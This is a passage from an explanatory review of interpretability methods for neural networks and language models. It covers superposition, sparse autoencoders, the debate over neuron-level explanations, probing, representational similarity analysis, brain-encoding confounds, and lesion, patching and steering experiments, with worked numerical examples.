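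Now suppose that "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and that only "dog" and "heart" are present. The readings for "dog" and "heart" are each $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while the reading for "apple" is $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. The network would miss "dog" and "heart" and detect "apple" instead. Superposition therefore works only if concepts that could be confused like this rarely occur together. Inspecting either neuron alone also reveals little, because each one helps represent nearly all the concepts.

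### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions. Anthropic (2023) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. For a vector of activations $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

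$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the columns huge.

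The method comes from a theory about the visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why neurons there respond to small edges at particular angles. They wrote a program that learned a set of patterns and rebuilt patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of them. It minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, a sum much like $L$. The learned patterns were small edges at various angles, similar to those that Hubel and Wiesel's neurons responded to most strongly. Olshausen and Field had to search for the best weights for each patch, whereas the encoder in a sparse autoencoder computes them in one step. They could also compare their patterns with recordings from real neurons, while someone who extracts features from a language model has no independent record of the model's true features.

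In Anthropic's first results, the autoencoder extracted thousands of features from 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, including some for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Later work exposed several weaknesses, one of which is that the decomposition is not unique. This is partly because of the loss function. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image of a red square activates both. An autoencoder with one feature for each can reconstruct this perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "red square" feature pointing halfway between them gives an equally perfect reconstruction, but its activity is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. An autoencoder with spare features will therefore tend to learn the combination, even if the network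 never uses it as a unit. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that one autoencoder's feature for "Einstein" could be split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately may learn different individual features, although the overall set of directions those features cover is more reproducible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams obtained different feature maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Researchers have also extracted plausible-looking features from networks with random weights.

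### The return to neurons

These problems led some researchers to look at neurons again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that explanations built from a language model's own feed-forward neurons could be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in an essay rejecting the explanation he had helped to popularise.

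In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from poor tools, poorly trained layers and a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron keeps its original meaning and gains related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later in training also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

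This reinterpretation can raise the neuron's selectivity index. Suppose its average activation is 9 for cats, 9 for cars, 1 for dogs and 1 for snails. Its index is about 0.42 when the pictures are sorted by object and 0.8 when they are sorted into pointed and rounded things. But a researcher who chooses the categories after seeing the responses can nearly always raise the index, so researchers need to test whether "V shape" predicts the neuron's responses to new pictures. The pool table and the snail are tests of that kind if Cammarata looked at them after forming the hypothesis.

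He also tested the theories against each other by retraining InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. If superposition caused the mixtures, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons had broader meanings. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. With architectural improvements that have become standard since 2014, between 99% and 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but it doesn't show how far the same explanation holds for language models.

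In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responded positively to French and negatively to cooking would count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

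Many commentators compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the 2023 figure does come from a different and much older model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty is in deciding what counts as a single meaning.

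### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with more systematic tests. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks (the experts). Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways. Using the descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Ablating a neuron and replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

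The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because the description has to predict activations token by token, and the model has to be able to use those predictions. Telling activating passages from random text is easier. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western state, because random text rarely mentions any of them. Tigges and colleagues also focus on strong activations and say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

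The ablation result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each had to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more of them. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect description. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert in its Qwen model untouched. When inneratom-ai ranked that expert's neurons together with the rest, the model had to keep 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

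Tuning experiments record what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what the neuron then does to the model's output. A feed-forward neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector fixed in training. Its contribution therefore always lies along the same line, however much the inputs vary.

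One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the Bible. The answers are John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases the neuron raises the probability of "John". The neuron looks polysemantic from the questions alone, and an automated description of its inputs did not include the name. Whether it has one meaning or two depends on whether "John" is a concept or just a word that two unrelated facts share.

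The researchers read the output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer would affect the model's final output, averaged over many pieces of text. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. These results depend on the quality of the lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions in its average are very noisy.

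The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so it doesn't establish that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

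### What critics of the neuron account dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update" to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The concept of a grandmother cell was vague in the same way. An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any list of inputs, so a unifying description is convincing only if it could have turned out to be wrong. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired for "pr", for strings of encoded web addresses and for some Bengali text. The addresses decoded to words with "pr", a match that loosening the description could not have produced.

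Nanda also worries that a neuron's effect might change entirely when another neuron fires with it, for example when a neuron for pointed objects fires together with one for socks. A researcher could likewise describe each of the two imaginary neurons for blue and green shapes perfectly and still overlook that together they represent colour. The tests of single-neuron descriptions might all miss this.

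A third criticism, made in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that the results depend on the prompts the researchers sampled, while one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has sampled. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), says researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. That is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since labelling every neuron would still leave their interactions unexplained.

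### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at the level where their method gave a clear result. For example, they may settle on single neurons because their recordings showed selective neurons, or on features because they trained an autoencoder. They can check this choice by looking at neighbouring levels. After finding a selective neuron, they can test whether the rest of the population still carries the information without it, as Rigotti and colleagues did for selectivity in monkeys. After finding a population pattern, they can test whether a few neurons are enough to produce the same behaviour.

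The best unit of explanation may differ from one behaviour to another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. For such a behaviour, a description of the algorithm would still hold after a list of neurons had gone out of date. To test Nanda's worry about combinations for a given behaviour, researchers could use descriptions of two neurons to predict the effects of ablating each one alone and both together. If the predictions hold for the single ablations but fail for the pair, the pair is the better unit for explaining that behaviour.

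## Decoding, representational similarity and comparison with brains

Researchers can study what information a layer's activations contain without first deciding whether neurons or features are the right unit. They train a probe on all the activations at once, and training finds a combination of them that helps predict the property being studied. Neuroscientists call this method decoding. Other methods compare two whole systems, such as a language model and the brain of someone reading the same text.

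### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the vector of activations $\mathbf{h}$ that one layer produces for each, and labels each sentence as past or present. The simplest kind of probe then computes

$$P(\text{past}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

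Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make this probability high for past-tense sentences and low for the others. The language model's own weights do not change. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) trained linear probes on BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time. Their probe for detailed parts of speech was right only 89.5% of the time, but this is a much stronger result because the baseline was 13.2%.

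A flexible probe may also learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can predict even meaningless labels better than chance. Probes can also succeed on networks with random weights. Simple probes reduce this risk but miss more of the information in a network. For example, the two imaginary neurons for blue and green shapes jointly identify the colour, but a linear probe could get at most three of the four shapes right.

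### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help them choose an answer. In one type of network, a probe could still read tense with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% when the same type of network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

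Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A researcher who had probed only the finished network might have concluded that it had learned about tense to do its task.

To find out whether BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues removed it. They trained a linear probe, deleted from the activations the direction that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than the most common label. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, each deletion replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

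$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}$$

They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting any direction could make its predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
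|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words. Phrase starts were also easy to decode, but removing the information about them did not make BERT's predictions worse. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random harmed predictions nearly as much.

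In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is usually hidden in training. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts in the situation it was trained for. It may also have used them in earlier layers, since the deletions affected only the activations used for the final prediction.

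Neuroscientists can't delete one piece of information from a person's brain like this. *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) instead tested whether decoded information was related to how fast people respond. A classifier learned a boundary between the brain activity for animate things, such as animals, and inanimate things. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should be quick to categorise pictures that evoke activity far from it, because the evidence for their category is clear.

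In their first dataset, 15 people had looked at 92 pictures in an fMRI scanner while doing an unrelated task. Other people categorised the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers could decode whether a picture showed something animate at 11,745 voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain image. At 6,410 voxels, a picture's distance from the boundary also predicted how quickly people categorised animate things. In a second dataset the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. Distance did not predict response times for inanimate things anywhere.

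These counts don't measure exactly how much information the brain uses, because the second test may be less sensitive than the first. Grootswagers and colleagues also caution that the brain may use the remaining information for other tasks, or combine it over larger areas. A correlation with response times doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either. Colourful objects, for example, might be both easier to recognise and further from the boundary.

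### Representational similarity analysis

To use a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), they can instead compare which stimuli two systems represent similarly. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes each system by a matrix of the distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli. The systems can have different numbers of units, because only the matrices have to be the same size.

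Suppose a person in a scanner sees a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, and a researcher records these responses in four voxels:

| Stimulus | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Bus | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A common measure of the dissimilarity between stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j)$$

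where $r$ is the correlation between their activation patterns. The patterns for the cat and the dog have a correlation of 0.9, so their dissimilarity is 0.1. The researcher does this for all six pairs, shows the same pictures to an image network, and calculates the dissimilarities in one of its layers. The next table lists the entries of the two matrices, with made-up values for the network:

| Pair | Brain (rank) | Network (rank) |
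|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.1 (1) | 0.3 (2) |
| Car and bus | 0.4 (2) | 0.2 (1) |
| Cat and bus | 1.0 (3) | 0.9 (3) |
| Dog and bus | 1.3 (4) | 1.2 (5) |
| Cat and car | 1.8 (5) | 1.1 (4) |
| Dog and car | 1.9 (6) | 1.5 (6) |

Finally, the researcher correlates the ranks. Four pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with $n = 6$ pairs the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{n(n^2-1)} = 0.89$$

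Ranks are useful here because dissimilarities in a brain and a network may be on quite different scales.

### When similarity scores mislead

A correlation as high as 0.89 could come mostly from the choice of pictures. If both systems separated animals from vehicles but otherwise ranked the pairs at random, the average correlation would still be 0.69. The systems could also use different features to make that separation. One could respond to fur and metal and the other to legs and wheels, since animals usually differ from vehicles in both respects.

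Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They demonstrated it with two artificial systems whose formulas they knew. In one, the similarity of two stimuli depended on the straight-line distance between them in a space of stimulus features. In the other, it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin, so stimuli in the same direction counted as identical however far apart they were. For a set of imaginary birds and bicycles, distance and angle ordered the pairs in nearly the same way, so the two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. With the same formulas, the correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes.

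The researchers found similar problems with recordings from monkeys and people. They argue that commonly used image sets are likely to produce misleadingly high scores, because the images fall into nested categories such as animals and faces. In the example above, testing a metal statue of a cat would help because it has a cat's shape without the fur.

RSA can also miss something that a network does reliably. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small network learned to output two features of its input. One was easy to compute, as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was hard and highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

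When the ratio is ten to one, changing the easy feature moves the activation pattern about three times as far as changing the hard one. The easy feature therefore dominates the distances in RSA. The network that output both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

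This is partly because networks learn simple features earlier, and what they learn first tends to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a non-linear feature in several ways, and two networks that get the same answers in different ways can have dissimilar activations. A high RSA score is only weak evidence that two networks work alike, and a low score is therefore also weak evidence that they do different things.

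### Predicting brain activity from a language model

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Participants read or hear a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the language model processes the same text. For each voxel $v$, the researcher fits weights $\mathbf{w}_v$ that predict the response $y_{v,s}$ to sentence $s$ from the activations $\mathbf{h}_s$ in one layer, usually by minimising

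$$\sum_s \left(y_{v,s} - \mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{h}_s - b_v\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_v\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a regression with more activations than sentences could fit the noise perfectly. The researcher then uses the weights to predict responses to text not used in the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels, is often called a brain score. Researchers may divide this score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the data.

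Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most influential early study in 2021. They compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, from 10 people reading short passages, 5 reading single sentences and 5 listening to stories. GPT-2 XL had the best overall results and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Transformers with random weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that their architecture might be brain-like.

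### What drives the fit

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets and traced much of this to the earlier researchers' random assignment of sentences to fitting and test sets. As a result, a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can predict the response to a passage's third sentence just by having activations for it that resemble those for the second and fourth.

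To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no information about the words. It gave similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. With the random division, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. On the passages, it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed well above zero.

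Keeping passages together also changed which layers seemed most brain-like. With the random division, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers had predicted responses to the passages best, but the middle layers did when passages were kept together. GPT-style models no longer consistently outperformed other kinds of language model. Models that use context still did better than fixed word vectors on every dataset, as Schrimpf's group had reported.

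Hadidi and colleagues also tested simple confounds, particularly position in the text and word rate (the number of words a person encounters in a given time). These predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and they fully accounted for the scores of untrained transformers, so a brain-like architecture isn't needed to explain those scores. The same group's earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), found that sentence length, position and fixed word vectors explained most of the trained models' scores on the passages. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more.

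Many researchers have already taken precautions against these problems. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics* (2023), for example, predicted brain activity from word rate, loudness and word frequency, then reported only how much a language model improved the prediction. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compared models trained on children's stories with models trained on computer code, kept sentences from the same passage together and averaged the scores over all layers. The averaging prevents researchers from choosing a favourable layer after seeing the results.

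Confounds do not fully explain the correlations between models and brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that these correlations persist across several changes of method and occur only for models trained on human language. If position alone explained them, the training data would probably not matter.

The claim that the brain predicts upcoming words has a separate problem. Researchers had found that the vector for a word can predict a listener's brain activity before the word begins, which seemed to show that the listener had anticipated it. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that relationships between neighbouring words could produce the same result. In "Statue of Liberty", the vector for "Liberty" carries information about "Statue",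 which the listener has just heard. It could therefore predict the brain's response to "Statue" even if the listener did not anticipate "Liberty".

### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

Even without confounds, a high score may not show that a model's representations resemble the brain's. Antonello (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, states the common assumption that an encoding model must use representations similar to the brain's if it accurately predicts brain responses to a range of new stimuli. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reject this assumption in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They cite Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in entirely different ways.

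Bowers and colleagues object mainly to how experimental design is handled. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, rates models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. One of its datasets came from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions, to find out how networks use shape. Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which discards the comparison that made the experiment informative. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by whether the models reproduce the results of controlled experiments, and they argue that image networks reproduce almost none of the findings in the psychology of vision.

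There is some direct evidence that a high score can have the wrong cause. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that in 2024 Malhotra and Bowers manipulated the images in a Brain-Score test of object recognition and found that the networks' predictions depended largely on the backgrounds, not the objects.

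Defenders of brain comparisons can reply that prediction still helps to rank theories. In one study that Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe, the later layers of a network trained to categorise pictures matched activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, better than any of 27 simpler vision models did. Storrs and Kriegeskorte insist on comparing models with one another because even raw pixels and untrained networks explain some brain activity. Bowers and colleagues answer that the models usually differ in architecture, training and much else, so researchers can rarely tell which difference produced the better score.

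Another reply is that two systems can share a mechanism at an abstract level while differing in detail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that image networks and the visual cortex share one in this way. The clock example does not refute him, but a high score is only weak evidence for his view if systems without that mechanism would score just as well.

Some researchers have responded by making the test harder. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a model of one brain region must also show the same pattern of similarity to other regions as the real region does. These patterns are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them. According to the paper, a high brain score may be enough for a neuroscientist who needs a tool for predicting responses, but a computational model of the visual cortex has to meet stricter criteria. The Transmitter's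 *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* proposes that neuroscientists treat AI models as laboratory organisms they can perturb and modify. This comes close to the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues ask for.

Researchers often estimate the noise ceiling from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people may compute the same thing in incompatible ways, so some of the activity this method counts as noise could be important to the computation, and a model could reach the ceiling without capturing it. They also suggest that very different networks may get similar brain scores because they all represent the simplest features most strongly.

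A high brain score has limited value for interpretability researchers, even if it reflects a real match between the language model and the brain. Nobody can fully explain how the brain understands language, so showing that a model resembles the brain doesn't explain how the model works.

### Choosing stimuli on which models disagree

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist who helped to develop RSA, proposes testing people with images that models classify differently. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he wrote with colleagues, he explains that natural images often can't distinguish between rival models. For example, people and models recognise ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so all the models predict human answers about equally well. Researchers can instead generate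 an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see.

One way to make such an image is to start with random pixels and adjust them to increase

$$\min\big(P_A(3 \mid \text{image}),\; P_B(7 \mid \text{image})\big)$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The minimum is high only if both models are confident in their conflicting answers. If most people see a 3, at least one prediction of model B was wrong. People may also see neither digit, which would count against both models.

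This uses the same logic as the blue banana and the yellow ball, except that a computer searches for the stimuli. It is useful when nobody knows which features the models rely on, because the researcher does not have to guess the relevant difference, such as colour or texture. The same approach could reduce the mimic effect in RSA if researchers chose stimuli for which rival models have different dissimilarity matrices.

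The winner of such a contest is only the best of the models tested. Two models that agree on every image would also remain indistinguishable, like the decimal and binary cash registers. Researchers would then have to look for other predictions on which the models disagree, such as the effects of damaging part of the system.

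## Lesions, stimulation and localisation

The errors a damaged cash register makes can show whether it works in decimal or binary. If the part that does the carrying breaks, the decimal register gets 8 + 2 wrong and 3 + 1 right, and the binary register does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have used this kind of evidence since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca linked patients' loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Interpretability researchers can choose exactly which part of a network to damage, but they still have to work out what that part normally does.

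### What a dissociation can establish

Suppose a patient does badly on a grammar test after a stroke but still does well in arithmetic. This is a single dissociation, and it may seem to show that the brain has a separate part for grammar. But both tests could depend on a shared resource, such as attention, with the grammar test needing more of it. The stroke might then have left enough for arithmetic and too little for grammar. A second patient can help to settle the matter, as in these invented scores:

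| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95% | 95% |
| Patient A | 50% | 90% |
| Patient B | 92% | 55% |

If both scores rise with one shared resource, Patient A must have less of it than Patient B, because A's grammar score is lower. A should then do no better than B in arithmetic, but A scores 90% and B scores 55%. A single resource therefore cannot explain both patients' scores, however hard either test is. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as much stronger evidence than a single dissociation.

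Many of them also took it as evidence of separate modules for the two abilities. David Plaut showed in 1995 that this does not follow. He studied a small network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Concrete words had many more features of meaning than abstract words. One set of connections led from letters to meaning, and a second set, called clean-up connections, shifted a roughly correct meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Damage to the first set harmed abstract words more, because clean-up worked better for words with many features. Severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more, because they depended more on clean-up.

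Plaut's lesions produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no module for either. The network's parts differed in function, but their functions did not correspond to the two kinds of word. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have different effects, depending on which connections they destroyed. A single patient with a striking pattern of deficits may therefore be an extreme case.

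### Lesions and stimulation inside a network

The simplest lesion in a network is zero ablation, which sets an activation to zero. But if a neuron's activation normally stays between 4 and 6, zero is outside the range that later layers receive. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that performance may then fall because the network is in an abnormal state, even if the neuron contributed nothing important.

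Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. This usually disrupts the network less, but a neuron whose activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half would be set to 5, a value it never produces.

Activation patching avoids that problem by using a value from another real input. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", a researcher might run it on "The keys on the cabinet" and patch in activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the model switches from "are" to "is", the patched activations carried information about number. But patching can only reveal what differs between the two inputs. A neuron that signals that a verb comes next would have the same activation in both sentences, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model's choice of verb depended on it. Patching several activations at once can also produce a combination that no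 real input would.

All three methods test whether a part is necessary. To test whether some parts are sufficient, researchers leave those parts alone and patch everything else. They call a small set of components and connections that can perform a task in this way a circuit. Hanna and colleagues measure its success as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_C$ is the score with everything outside the circuit patched, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score with everything patched. Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". If it is 0.8 in the intact model, −0.8 with everything patched and 0.56 with only the circuit intact, then $F$ is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. The circuit has recovered 85% of the model's performance.

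Neuroscientists can also stimulate a brain region. In 2006 Arash Afraz and colleagues passed small currents through face-selective sites in monkeys' brains, which made the monkeys more likely to report seeing a face. The counterpart in a language model is steering, which adds a direction to the running vector. To steer towards Paris, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, averaged a model's activations on sentences about Paris and subtracted its average on neutral ones. They then changed the running vector $h$ to

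$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the resulting direction and $c$ sets the dose as a fraction of the vector's length. They counted the steering as successful only if it raised the probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had neither.

The effect first grew with the dose and then shrank as the model's output deteriorated, so testing a single dose can be misleading. Researchers often set the dose in raw units instead of as a fraction of $\lVert h\rVert$. Across five sizes of the Qwen3 model, the same raw dose ranged from 12% to 27% of $\lVert h\rVert$. With raw units, one fixed layer and a simple measure of success, larger models seemed easier to steer, but correcting any one of these choices removed the trend.

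Wu and colleagues also raised the activation of the single neuron most selective for a concept. This made the output worse without introducing the concept, whereas steering along a direction across many neurons could turn a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. Similarly, the current in a monkey's brain may produce activity that seeing faces never would.

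### The search for a language network

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network with a functional localiser. They scan a person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. People with damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or reason about what others believe.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to 18 language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords. After every layer they recorded the running vector, and they treated each number in it as a unit, which gave Llama-3-8B 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They then ranked the units by

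$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

where $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are a unit's average activation sizes for sentences and nonwords, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. The top 1%, about 1,310 units in Llama-3-8B, formed the "language network".

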